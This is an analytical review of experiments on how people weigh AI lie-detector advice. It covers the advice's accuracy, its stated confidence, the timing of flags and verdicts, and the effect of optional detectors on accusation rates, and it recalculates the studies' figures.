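| Judges who could adjust by ten points | 67% | 0.74 | 60% | 74% |

### Overruling and adjusting

The judges who could overrule the detector did no better than chance, and performed almost the same as judges who had no advice. They accepted more of the true statements than the detector did, but missed three out of four lies.

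The judges who saw the detector's scores seem to have ignored them almost completely. They agreed with the detector on 46.8% of the statements, against 47.1% for the judges who never saw its scores. Chance alone would produce about 46% agreement, since the detector labelled just under 60% of the statements deceptive and the judges about a quarter. The judges also showed little ability to pick out the detector's errors. They agreed with it on 47% of the statements it had classified correctly (101 of 215) and 46% of those it had got wrong (44 of 95).

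This result is surprisingly poor, because judges could have agreed with the detector by leaving the slider alone. In Lai and Tan's experiment, even a label alone made people more accurate. The instructions may partly explain the result, since they asked judges to adjust the program's judgment, and some judges may have thought they were supposed to change it. The detector also gave 180 of the 325 statements a score between 40 and 60, so a small movement of the slider was often enough to reverse the verdict. Another proposed explanation is that judges saw the score only after they had formed an impression.

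The ten-point limit prevented most of the loss of accuracy. Judges in that condition corrected 23 of the detector's errors and introduced 28 new ones, so they were slightly less accurate than the detector, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Their changes lowered accuracy on lies by 16 points and raised accuracy on truths by 14, while the AUC hardly moved. An operator could get much the same result without judges by raising the detector's threshold.

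Kleinberg and Verschuere also looked at the 101 statements that the detector classified with the least certainty, those with scores between 45 and 55. Websites often let software handle clear cases and pass uncertain ones like these to human moderators. The detector's accuracy on these statements was 56%. Judges reached 47% without advice, 49% when they could overrule the detector and 53% when they could adjust. The samples are small, but the results do not support passing this kind of detector's uncertain cases to people.

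### Truth bias as an explanation

Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute the result to truth bias. Judges mostly moved the scores towards "truthful", whether or not the statement was true. This fits the low accusation rate, as well as the rise in accuracy on true statements and the sharp drop on false ones.

Truth bias cannot fully explain this result, however. If judges had lowered every score by 15 points, the statements would have kept the same order of suspicion and the AUC would have stayed at 0.75. It fell to 0.49, so the judges must also have lost the information in the scores.

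Kleinberg and Verschuere report that judges who could overrule the detector moved lies towards truth almost twice as far as they moved truths. The judges need not have recognised the lies to do this. Suppose that a judge ignores the detector and rates every statement 40. A lie with a score of 60 moves by 20 points and a truth with a score of 50 moves by only ten, because the detector had given the lie a higher score. Most plausibly, the judges replaced the scores with their own impressions, which leaned towards truth and contained almost no information about who was lying.

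The experiment may have given judges too little chance to use their own knowledge. Kleinberg and Verschuere point out that every participant had a different plan, so judges often could not know what was normal for that plan. A customs officer who has heard thousands of travellers describe the same kind of trip might do better. The judges also received no guidance on signs of deception and no explanation of the score. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that more transparent advice might reduce unjustified overruling, and both later worked on an experiment that tested two kinds of transparency.

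### Stated accuracy and stated confidence

Loconte and colleagues (2025) used 406 statements, half of them deceptive, about hospital stays, car accidents and missed deadlines at work. They analysed answers from 373 participants, who each read ten statements. Every statement came with a reason its writer might have lied, for example to get more money from an insurer. According to truth-default theory, such a hint should make people more suspicious than usual.

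The researchers knew which statements were true, so they could make the fictitious detector right 54% or 89% of the time, and they told participants how accurate it was. The detector's score appeared on a slider from −50 (certainly deceptive) to +50 (certainly truthful). It fell into one of five ranges of about ten points, from "indecisive" near the middle to "very confident" at the ends. Participants answered on a second slider with the same scale. This slider was set to 0 at the start, so they could not accept the advice by doing nothing.

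The main measure was the deviation, the participant's rating minus the detector's score. When the detector's verdict was "deceptive", participants ended up 19.4 points closer to the truthful end on average. When it was "truthful", they ended up 5.3 points closer to the deceptive end. They stayed closer to the detector that they believed was more accurate, as the average deviations show:

| Detector's verdict | Detector with 54% accuracy | Detector with 89% accuracy |
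|---|---:|---:|
| Deceptive | 21.8 points towards truth | 17.0 points towards truth |
| Truthful | 7.8 points towards deception | 2.7 points towards deception |

Participants with the accurate detector reached an AUC of 0.76, well below the detector's own 0.90, so they would have done better by copying its scores. Those with the poor detector reached 0.57, against the detector's own 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had no group without advice, so it does not show how much the accurate detector helped. But the gap between 0.57 and 0.76 suggests that it helped a great deal, in contrast to the 2020 result.

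The detector's confidence was less useful than it looked. The researchers assigned it at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. This is why the detector's AUC is almost the same as its accuracy. Let *a* be the accuracy, and take one lie and one truth at random. With probability *a*², the detector classifies both correctly and gives the lie the higher suspicion score. With probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), it classifies only one of them correctly, so both get the same verdict, and the random confidence puts the lie ahead half the time. If it gets both wrong, the truth always looks more suspicious. Therefore

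AUC = *a*² + ½ × 2*a*(1 − *a*) = *a*.

Participants in this experiment could ignore the detector's confidence scores without loss as long as they followed its labels, but this would usually not be true of a real detector, whose scores tend to contain more information than its labels.

An accuracy figure can also protect people from bad advice. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of an old television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. Participants earned money for picking the truthful contestant. They guessed, saw a guess generated by GPT-4 and could then switch to it. The researchers selected transcripts so that GPT-4's guesses were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

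Participants who did not know the accuracy of the worst adviser relied on it so much that they did significantly worse than on their own. Those who were told its accuracy showed no such loss. The best adviser helped participants about equally whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to expectations, because people who knew nothing about an adviser assumed that it was good. Comparisons between advisers are unreliable because each adviser came with a different set of five transcripts, and participants did worse than chance on the worst adviser's set even before they saw its guesses. This problem does not affect the comparison between participants who knew an adviser's accuracy and those who did not.

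Judges in the 2020 experiment also received no accuracy figure, but they made the opposite mistake and ignored a useful detector. Without the figure, people fall back on what they already believe about the machine and themselves, so they may trust it too much or too little.

### Whether people reject confident accusations

Participants deviated more from the accurate detector's scores when it was more confident, especially when it accused someone of lying. Loconte and colleagues had expected the opposite. They concluded that people are averse to confident verdicts, and wrote in the paper's title that humans "incorrectly reject" confident accusations. In a June press account, *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, Setionago (2026) went further, with a headline that attributed the behavior to people not wanting to accuse others of lying.

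The deviations do not establish this. Suppose a judge would rate a statement +10 on her own, or slightly believable, and gives her impression and the detector's score equal weight. If the detector's score is −10, she ends up at 0, a deviation of 10 points from that score. If it is −40, she ends up at −15, a deviation of 25 points. By this measure, she resisted the more confident verdict more. Yet that verdict moved her rating by 25 points instead of 10, and led her to call the statement deceptive when the weaker one would have left her undecided.

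More generally, if *w* is the weight that a judge gives to the advice, then

final rating = (1 − *w*) × own impression + *w* × advice,

deviation = final rating − advice = (1 − *w*) × (own impression − advice).

If a judge gives the advice any fixed weight below 100%, the deviation grows as the advice moves away from her own impression. The judge in the example would have to raise the weight from 50% to 80% to deviate no further from a score of −40 than from one of −10. If she trusted confident scores more and gave them a weight of 70%, she would still look averse to confidence on this measure. The ends of the scale add to the problem. Ratings cannot go below −50, so when the score is −50, even a careless or random answer counts as a move towards truth.

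People normally give advice only partial weight. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) summarises experiments in which people estimated quantities and moved their answers almost 50% of the way towards advice they considered perfect, about 30% towards average advice and about 10% towards bad advice. It adds that people usually follow confident advice more willingly and extreme advice less.

The final ratings give a better picture than the deviations. They can be reconstructed approximately by adding the average deviations from the supplement to Loconte and colleagues' preprint to the middle of each score range:

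| Detector's score | Final rating, 54% accuracy | Final rating, 89% accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| −50 to −40 | −6 | −19 |
| −39 to −30 | −7 | −9 |
| −29 to −20 | −3 | −10 |
| −19 to −10 | +1 | −3 |
| −9 to −1 | +1 | +3 |
| +1 to +9 | +11 | +13 |
| +10 to +19 | +15 | +19 |
| +20 to +29 | +14 | +21 |
| +30 to +39 | +22 | +26 |
| +40 to +50 | +22 | +30 |

With the accurate detector, participants were most suspicious of the statements that it labelled deceptive with the most confidence. Their judgments were slightly on the side of truth when the detector's confidence in that label was low, and fell to −19 when its confidence was very high. Even so, their judgments were less extreme than the detector's.

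A judge who used one fixed weight would produce ratings much like these. With average deviations of 19.4 and −5.3 and an average score of about 25 points either side of zero, the formula gives a weight of 50% and an own impression of +14. Separate calculations give a weight of about 60% for the accurate detector and 40% for the poor one. These are estimates, since Loconte and colleagues did not ask for a rating before showing the advice, but a fixed weight can explain the averages without any special aversion to confidence.

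Very confident accusations by the poor detector are a possible exception. The formula predicts a final rating of about −11 for these, but participants' was −6, so they may have discounted the accusations somewhat. That would be sensible, because high confidence is not justified for a detector that is right 54% of the time.

Loconte and colleagues' preprint does not discuss partial weighting. In its second analysis, which ignores the direction of each deviation, the deviations grew with confidence only for accusations. This does not settle the matter either. If people start at about +14, an accusation moves further from their own view as confidence rises. An acquittal first moves closer to their view and then away from it only at the higher confidence levels, so the size of the deviation changes less.

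To test directly whether people are averse to confidence, researchers could ask them for a rating before and after the advice, then calculate the weight of advice. This is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first answer. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) describes it as a common metric in the psychology of advice. If the weight fell as confidence rose, people would be averse to confidence.

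An experiment outside deception detection found the opposite of aversion. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles, then let them revise their answers after seeing advice from a simulated AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Participants accepted confident advice more often, including when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence matched the quality of the advice, but by only two points where it was misleading. The result may not carry over to judging lies, because people can check the solution to a logic puzzle and don't have to accuse anyone. Still, there is only weak evidence for hiding a detector's confidence on the grounds that people recoil from it.

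Two other findings do not depend on this interpretation. Participants with the accurate detector lost a good part of its information. They must also have added impressions of their own that varied from statement to statement and had little to do with the truth, because pulling all scores towards the same point would have left the AUC unchanged.

People also ended up much further from the detector's judgment when it called a statement deceptive than when it called one truthful. This is consistent with an initial tendency to believe statements. In the 2020 experiment, judges without advice called only about a quarter of the statements deceptive. But the difference does not show that people object to accusations from a machine in particular. Loconte and colleagues mention reluctance to accuse as one possible explanation, because a false accusation has social consequences, but they did not measure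 it.

### Judges' belief in their own skill

After the ten statements, participants compared their performance with the detector's on a scale from 1 (the detector is better) to 10 (I am better). The average rating was 6.5 for the detector with 54% accuracy and 6.0 for the one with 89%, both above the midpoint of 5.5. Participants who thought they were slightly better than the weaker detector were not far wrong, since its accuracy equals the human average in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. However, those who had seen the 89% figure and still thought they were as good as the detector were badly mistaken.

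Participants rated the average person slightly higher than themselves, at 6.7 against the poor detector and 6.1 against the accurate one. The abstract of the published version accordingly says that participants overestimated "humans'" ability to detect deception, where the preprint had said "their own". The mistake seems to be a belief that people in general are good at this task.

Participants who rated themselves higher also deviated more from the detector (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who rated the average person higher (0.29). Both correlations are modest, and the direction of causation is uncertain because participants gave the ratings after the task. Someone who had just overruled the detector several times may have rated herself highly to be consistent. Taking these ratings into account did not change the results of the main analysis.

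People who judge videos can be overconfident in the same way. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which people earned money for recognising false statements in 30-second videos. The participants had little ability to do this and were significantly overconfident about it. Loconte and colleagues suggest telling judges how poorly people detect lies and measuring whether they then rely more on a detector. The 89% figure alone evidently did not make judges rely more on the detector, perhaps because it does not show how well people detect lies.

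### Incentives and excluded participants

Loconte and colleagues paid every participant a flat £1.80, so participants had little reason to think hard about how much weight to give the detector. A lack of payment for accuracy cannot explain truth bias in general, because judges in the 2020 experiment received a bonus for each correct answer and showed an even clearer bias. But the flat payment could have made the ratings noisier, and noise alone lowers the AUC and increases deviations from extreme scores.

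The sample was also smaller than planned. The researchers had calculated that they needed 454 participants. They recruited 493 but excluded 120, leaving 373. They excluded 66 people for failing to set a slider to a requested position, 52 for failing to pick out the detector's stated accuracy from six options after the task, and two for giving suspiciously repetitive answers.

In the remaining sample, the effect of confidence on accusations and acquittals depended on the detector's accuracy. Loconte and colleagues call this three-way interaction their most important result, but it was small, and it was no longer significant at their chosen level of 1% when they included the excluded participants. They think this suggests that attention matters. That is plausible, but real judges may also forget how accurate their software is, so excluding participants who forgot makes the stated accuracy look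 more influential than it would be in practice. In the full sample, accusations and acquittals still differed, and the stated accuracy still affected that difference.

Participants also did not know whether an accusation would have consequences for the writer. Loconte and colleagues think people might resist confident accusations even more if they knew. Whether the judge asked for advice may also matter. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) found that people who requested a detector's prediction followed its accusations more readily than people who received one without asking.

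## Experiments on showing the machine's warning before or after the evidence

Judges in the 2020 experiment ignored the detector's score, which they saw only after reading a statement. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think the order may explain this. People who already have an opinion compare the advice with it and may discount the advice, whereas people who see the advice first can look for evidence that supports it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested this by showing some people a warning before a video and others the same warning afterwards.

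### Promises on Golden Balls

The videos came from *Golden Balls*, a British game show that ran from 2007 to 2009. In the last round, two contestants play for a prize that averaged more than £13,000. They talk for about 20 seconds, and then each secretly chooses "split" or "steal". The table shows what a contestant wins.

| | Opponent splits | Opponent steals |
|---|---|---|
| Contestant splits | Half the prize | Nothing |
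| Contestant steals | Whole prize | Nothing |

Stealing never pays less than splitting, and it pays twice as much if the opponent splits. Whether contestants plan to split or steal, they need their opponent to split, and the obvious way to achieve this is to promise to split too. The promise is not binding. Almost all contestants say they will split, but 46% steal.

The promises still contain some information, because some people dislike breaking their word. Contestants who promised explicitly and without conditions stole less often. Earlier research on the show found that contestants who chose statements they could later defend as true stole more often.

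The record of the contestants' choices shows who kept their promises. However, a contestant may promise sincerely and then change their mind, so the model and the viewers were predicting broken promises, which is not quite the same as detecting lies.

### The model and the viewers

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had videos of 430 contestants. Software estimated the emotions on their faces, the direction of their gaze, and the pitch and loudness of their voices. The researchers added the number of words, how positive the words were, the kind of promise, the contestant's age and gender, and the prize. They trained a model on 302 videos using boosted regression trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. On the other 128 videos, the model predicted 65.6% of the choices correctly and had an AUC of 0.71.

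This is a modest result. In those 128 videos, 43% of the contestants stole, so a model that always predicted "split" would have been right 57% of the time. With so few videos, the margin of error is about plus or minus eight percentage points. Some of the model's cues also have no obvious connection with honesty. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's 2023 working paper, image quality influenced the predictions more than an explicit promise to split did.

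Viewers did worse than the model. In the first experiment, 615 people watched 20 videos each and were right 53.5% of the time, with an AUC of 0.53. Telling some of them the contestant's choice after each guess did not make them more accurate. Another group watched the videos without sound and did no better than chance, so what little ability the viewers had seems to have come from the conversation.

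### Early and late flags

The second experiment had 597 participants, who all watched the same 20 videos. They used a scale from 0 to 100 to estimate the chance that the contestant would steal, and a bonus rewarded honest estimates. For eight of the videos, the model was more than 70% sure of the contestant's choice. Participants in the two flag groups saw flags on four of these, two marking a high risk of stealing and two a low risk. The four flagged videos varied, so the researchers could compare predictions for the same video with and without its flag.

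Three of the four flags were correct, but participants did not know how accurate the flags were. The 202 people in the early group saw the flag on a screen before the video. The 191 people in the late group watched the video, thought about their guess, and then saw the flag on the next screen, where they entered their guess. The 204 people in the control group saw no flags.

| | No flags | Early flags | Late flags |
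|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted chance of stealing, low-risk flag | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Predicted chance of stealing, high-risk flag | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct guesses, low-risk flag | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct guesses, high-risk flag | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Correct guesses, unflagged videos | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| Correct guesses, all videos | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |

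(The figures for the control group in the first four rows refer to the same videos without their flags.)

Without flags, viewers thought stealing only six points more likely in the high-risk videos than in the low-risk ones. Early flags widened this gap to 38 points and late flags to 16. The model's own predictions for flagged videos were about 14% and 79% in a related experiment, a gap of 65 points. If viewers averaged their own impression with the model's prediction, the weight *w* that they gave to the model follows from

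gap with flags = (1 − *w*) × 6.3 + *w* × 65.

This gives a weight of about 54% for early flags and 17% for late ones. The figures are approximate because viewers saw only the words "very high" or "very low", not percentages.

Early flags helped most where the model predicted stealing. Viewers without flags usually believed these contestants' promises, so they were right only 40.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy was 60.9% with early flags. The rise to 46.9% with late flags could be due to chance.

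The gain across all 20 videos overstates the benefit. The early group was 4.8 points more accurate than the control group, but about half of that difference came from the 16 unflagged videos. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference on those videos to chance, since the early group was ahead before it saw its first flag. On the flagged videos alone, the early group was right about 64% of the time, while viewers who copied the flags would have been right 75% of the time.

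Both flag groups also rated stealing about three points more likely on the unflagged videos than the control group did. Perhaps the flags reminded viewers that contestants might be lying. In an earlier study, by contrast, warnings on some false news headlines made the other headlines seem more accurate. Some flags in the *Golden Balls* experiment were reassuring, so viewers had little reason to take a missing flag as a sign of honesty. The increase may not be robust, because in the related experiment, where 256 people saw each flag together with its video, it was only about one point and could have been due to chance.

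### Wrong flags

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's main results do not show how viewers responded to the wrong flags, but the related experiment in their working paper allows a rough estimate. All the flags in that experiment were correct, and viewers' guesses agreed with 81.4% of the low-risk flags and 68.6% of the high-risk ones.

Suppose that the early group followed correct flags at the same rates, and that one flag in four of each kind was wrong. If viewers followed wrong flags just as often, they would have been right on

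0.75 × 0.814 + 0.25 × 0.186 = 66% of the videos with low-risk flags, and

0.75 × 0.686 + 0.25 × 0.314 = 59% of the videos with high-risk flags.

If viewers had rejected every wrong flag, they would have reached 86% and 76%. They actually reached 66.6% and 60.9%, so they probably followed wrong flags almost as readily as correct ones. This estimate is uncertain because the videos flagged in the two experiments could not have been exactly the same. Even a direct analysis would have little data, since only two of the eight flagged videos were wrongly flagged.

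If viewers cannot tell wrong flags from correct ones, showing flags early is a bad idea when the model is poor. Across correct and wrong flags together, the results imply that the early group followed about 78% of flags and the late group about 60%. If only 40% of the flags had been correct and viewers had followed them at the same rates, the early group would have been right on about 45% of flagged videos and the late group on 48%. Before showing warnings early, a website should therefore check that they are right more often than wrong on its own material.

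People also struggle to catch an algorithm's errors when they review its output in other tasks. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants supervised an algorithm that estimated people's performance. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors and 64% of those with smaller errors, and they made smaller adjustments when the errors were large.

### Confirmation bias and other explanations

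Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the effect of timing to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. A viewer who sees the flag first and expects a contestant to steal may notice a forced smile and take it as proof, while one who has already decided that the contestant seems honest may dismiss the flag as a mistake.

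Participants' own accounts fit this explanation. In the early group, 71% said they had trusted the algorithm or combined its prediction with their own view, compared with 35% in the late group. More of the late group said they had relied only on their own judgment (40% against 17%). These figures exclude the 14% of answers that two independent raters classified differently.

The results also count against two other explanations. The two groups spent about the same time on each video (36.5 and 38.2 seconds), which suggests that early flags did not give viewers an excuse to watch less carefully. Seeing the flag first also does not seem to have made viewers think the algorithm more accurate, since both groups believed that about 60% of the flags were correct and both underestimated its accuracy.

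Anchoring could produce the same pattern as confirmation bias. Viewers may start from the flag's estimate, such as a 70% chance of stealing, and adjust it too little after watching the video, even if they see the contestant's behaviour no differently. The distinction matters for design because a judge who has only anchored on a score might correct it after a reminder to consider the evidence separately, while a judge who now remembers the contestant as nervous would find this harder.

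The late group also had less opportunity to use the flag, because it appeared after the video and viewers could not watch the contestant again with the warning in mind. When the flag appeared together with the video in the related experiment, viewers put the chance of stealing at 28.7% and 62.4%, nearly the same as with early flags. The flag may therefore only need to appear while people are still examining the evidence.

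Serra-Garcia and Gneezy did not record what the late group believed before seeing the flag, or which cues either group noticed. A better test of confirmation bias would be to flag videos at random and ask viewers afterwards how nervous or friendly each contestant seemed. If the flags changed those descriptions, viewers must have interpreted the same behaviour differently.

### A verdict before or after the AI's assessment

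If early advice draws people into a machine's errors, asking them to commit to a verdict first might protect them. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with criminal cases. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty, not whether witnesses were lying. They all read the testimonies first, then received the advice either before or after giving their own verdict. The *Golden Balls* experiment instead varied whether the advice came before the evidence.

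In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three cases with seven testimonies each. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The 76 people in the AI-first group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict without the rating on the screen. The 74 people in the judge-first group gave their own verdict and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. Participants could choose a high, medium or low probability.

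In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the judge-first group gave a correct verdict, compared with 36.8% of the AI-first group. In the two cases where the AI was right, 35.1% of the judge-first group got both right, compared with 63.2% of the AI-first group. Both results show that seeing the AI's rating moved people's verdicts towards it.

However, the advantage of judging first did not last. After the judge-first group saw the wrong rating, its share of correct answers fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly different from the AI-first group's 34.2% at the same step. Few people adopted the wrong rating outright (10 in the judge-first group and 15 in the AI-first group). The AI's error left more people undecided, since the other 32 and 35 without a correct answer must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option.

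The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous testimonies and let participants give their verdict as a probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the testimonies pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the judge-first group put the probability of guilt at 18.1 and the AI-first group at 28.2. When the testimonies pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the ratings were 79.8 and 70.8. The order made no significant difference when the AI was right, because people could already judge these cases well without help.

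The groups again did about equally well when they could see the wrong advice. In the judge-first group, 31.3% answered all three of those cases correctly, compared with 29.5% in the AI-first group. A first verdict therefore protects against the machine's errors only if somebody keeps and uses it. Agudo and colleagues suggest having people judge first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party resolve disagreements.

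In other tasks, people may do better if they make a judgment before seeing the machine's. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated the risk that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they gave one estimate before seeing the algorithm's assessment and another afterwards. In a second experiment they describe, people tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer followed it less, and did better when it was wrong, than those who saw it beforehand.

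Unlike people with five clear testimonies, the *Golden Balls* viewers had impressions that were nearly useless, so they risked little by letting a flag that was right three times in four override them. Most deception experiments resemble *Golden Balls* in this respect. An investigator who has documents or can question a suspect may be closer to the participants in Agudo and colleagues' experiments, and would have more reason to form a view before seeing a detector's score.

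### Timing and the conflicting studies

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy argue that timing could explain why people use algorithmic advice in some studies and ignore it in others. They list 13 studies from medicine, law, recruitment and other fields. In nine, people received the advice before forming a judgment, and it affected their decisions. In the other four, including Kleinberg and Verschuere's, they received it afterwards, and it had little effect.

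This split is weaker evidence than it appears, because the studies differed in much more than timing. One of the four late studies measured how willing patients were to let a medical AI make the decision, which depends on their attitude to machines as well as on when they receive advice. Another found no overall effect of risk scores on sentencing, although judges did change how they sentenced. Not all the listed effects were beneficial, either. One of the nine early studies is listed because 79% of participants agreed with an expert system that was wrong.

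Other experiments do not fit this pattern. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment, participants made their own guess first, but those who did not know how bad the worst adviser was still relied on it too much. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, people who bought a lie detector's prediction followed it closely, even though they had already read the statement. Whether people want the advice may matter more than when they receive it.

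Timing alone is also unlikely to explain why judges in the 2020 experiment ignored the detector completely, since even late flags had some influence on the *Golden Balls* viewers. Those flags were rare and appeared only when the model was fairly sure, whereas Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges saw a score for every statement, often an uncertain one, and were told to adjust it. To find out how much the order contributed, researchers could repeat the 2020 experiment with the same statements, scores and instructions, but show half of the judges the score before they start reading.

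## Experiment on lie-detection software and the rate of accusations

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, by Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and three colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants could choose whether to consult a detector and an accusation could hurt the accused. Its main measure was the accusation rate. A manager who suspects a job applicant of lying is in a similar position. She can usually choose whether to consult a detector, and the applicant may lose the job if she accuses him. In the experiments on hotel reviews and *Golden Balls*, participants did not have this choice, and a wrong verdict hurt nobody.

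### Weekend plans and a cost to the accused

The researchers first asked 986 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to describe something they intended to do the next weekend and to write a short text arguing that the statement was true. Participants then saw four other people's plans and marked the ones they were not going to carry out themselves. The researchers picked one of these at random, and the participant had to present it as their own. Participants earned £2 if a later reader believed the false statement, which gave them a financial reason to lie well that the liars in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment lacked.

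After removing writers who had not followed the instructions, the researchers had 1,536 statements from 768 people, one true and one false from each. They fine-tuned BERT on four fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each statement had been classified by a version of the detector that was not trained on it. The detector was right on 66.86% of the statements. It labeled 81% of the lies and 47% of the true statements as lies, or 64% of all statements, although only half were lies. Every writer produced the true statement first, so the detector may have partly learned signs of fatigue.

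Another 2,040 people acted as judges. Each read one of 510 statements and decided whether it was true or false. The researchers told them that half of all statements were lies and paid them 50 pence for a correct answer. According to the working paper *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023), judges also knew that an accusation would cost the writer £2. The writer lost the money even if the accusation was false.

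The researchers assigned 510 judges at random to each of four conditions:

- Judges with no detector decided alone and learned of its existence only afterwards.
- Judges with imposed advice always saw the detector's verdict, "true statement" or "false statement".
- Judges with optional advice could buy the verdict for five pence.
- Judges in the refusal condition could also ask to buy it, but those who asked learned that it was unavailable and got their money back.

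The refusal condition is the cleverest part of the design because it measures how often people who want a lie detector make accusations when they do not get one. These people may be more suspicious to begin with.

### More accusations and more false accusations

Judges with no detector accused 19.2% of the writers, although they knew that half of the statements were lies. The accusation rate rose to 30.4% with imposed advice and 31.8% with optional advice. It was 23.1% in the refusal condition, not significantly different from the rate with no detector.

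A higher accusation rate could mean more liars caught, more honest people accused, or both. Von Schenk and colleagues report what share of the accusations in each condition was correct, so both numbers can be calculated. The last two rows of the table give the results, assuming that each group judged 255 lies and 255 truths. These results reproduce the published accuracy figures exactly.

| | No detector | Refusal | Imposed advice | Optional advice | Detector alone |
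|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accusation rate | 19.2% | 23.1% | 30.4% | 31.8% | 63.9% |
| Accuracy | 46.5% | 48.4% | 56.5% | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Lies caught, out of 255 | 40 | 55 | 94 | 83 | 206 |
| Truths called lies, out of 255 | 58 | 63 | 61 | 79 | 120 |

Judges who were always shown the detector's verdict made 57 more accusations than judges with no detector, of which 54 were correct and three were false. Judges who could choose whether to see the verdict made 64 more, of which 43 were correct and 21 were false. These counts only partly support the title of Advanced Science News' *AI lie detectors lead people to make more false accusations*. False accusations clearly increased only among judges who had the choice, and even that increase is barely significant by an ordinary test of two proportions.

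Chance probably made imposed advice look better than it was. Judges with no detector accused more honest writers than liars, which is worse than guessing. With the same number of accusations distributed at random, they would have accused 49 honest writers instead of 58. The number for imposed advice can be smoothed in the same way. Judges accused 40.2% of the writers whom the detector called liars and 13.0% of the others. If they could not tell the detector's errors from its correct verdicts, they would be expected to accuse

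120 × 0.402 + 135 × 0.130 = 66 honest writers.

The same calculation for optional advice gives about 70, so by this estimate the two ways of providing advice hardly differ. Each adds roughly 17 to 21 false accusations per 255 honest people, and about twice as many correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accuse an honest person than to believe a liar.

The increase in accusations was very uneven among the judges with optional advice. The 160 who bought the verdict accused 58.1% of the writers and were right 58.1% of the time, which means they accused as many honest writers as they believed. This false accusation rate of 50% was slightly higher than the detector's. The 350 judges who did not buy the verdict accused 19.7% of all writers. An honest writer's risk of being accused therefore depended heavily on whether the judge chose to buy the verdict.

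An earlier experiment by the same team found a similar pattern. According to the abstract of *Lie detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (2022), 33% of participants chose to use the detector. The accusation rate was 25% without it and 86% among users who received a "lie" verdict. False accusations were 18 percentage points higher among users, and missed lies were 36 points lower. The similar results make it less likely that the uptake and the users' readiness to accuse were due to chance, although this was not an independent replication.

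### Imposed and requested verdicts

Judges followed 84.9% of the "lie" verdicts they had bought and 40.2% of those the researchers imposed on them. The difference was much smaller for "truth" verdicts, at 94.4% against 87.0%. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people who receive unrequested advice follow it more readily when it does not require them to accuse anyone.

Trusting this detector's "truth" verdicts somewhat more than its "lie" verdicts would be reasonable, since 73% of the "truth" verdicts were right (135 of 184) and only 63% of the "lie" verdicts were (206 of 326). But judges did not know these figures, so they could not have based their decisions on them. A judge who cared only about the bonus and had no useful impression of her own should have followed both kinds of verdict, since both were right more often than not.

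The gap between 87% and 40% also exaggerates the difference in the verdicts' influence. Judges with no detector already believed 81% of the statements, so most would have agreed with a "truth" verdict anyway. A fairer measure is the share of judges who would have disagreed with the verdict but adopted it. For imposed advice, this can be estimated from the accusation rate with no detector:

"lie" verdicts: (40.2 − 19.2) / (100 − 19.2) = 26%

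"truth" verdicts: (19.2 − 13.0) / 19.2 = 32%.

For buyers, the right comparison is with the judges who asked for the verdict and did not get it, who accused 28.0% of the writers:

"lie" verdicts: (84.9 − 28.0) / (100 − 28.0) = 79%

"truth" verdicts: (28.0 − 5.6) / 28.0 = 80%.

These estimates assume that, without advice, judges would have accused writers equally often whatever the detector's verdict. If that is roughly right, the detector was about as persuasive when it accused a writer as when it cleared one. Judges followed fewer of its accusations mainly because they started out believing most people.

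### Whether people who did not ask ignored the advice

von Schenk and colleagues offer a simple account of the difference between imposed and requested advice. About three in ten people would have asked for the verdict, and these follow it closely. The other seven in ten ignore it completely, even when it is on their screen.

The account can be tested by mixing the two groups. In the optional condition, 31.4% of judges bought the verdict and accused 84.9% of the writers whom the detector called liars. The others accused 19.7% of all writers. If imposing the advice changed nothing about either group, the accusation rate after an imposed "lie" verdict should be

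0.314 × 84.9% + 0.686 × 19.7% = 40.2%,

which is exactly the observed rate. For "truth" verdicts, the mixture predicts 15.3%, and the observed rate of 13.0% is within the range of chance.

The fit is close, but it does not prove that anyone ignored the advice completely. With samples of this size, the accusation rate after a "lie" verdict among people who would not have asked could have been between about 11% and 28%. A rate near 28% would mean that the verdict had some effect on them.

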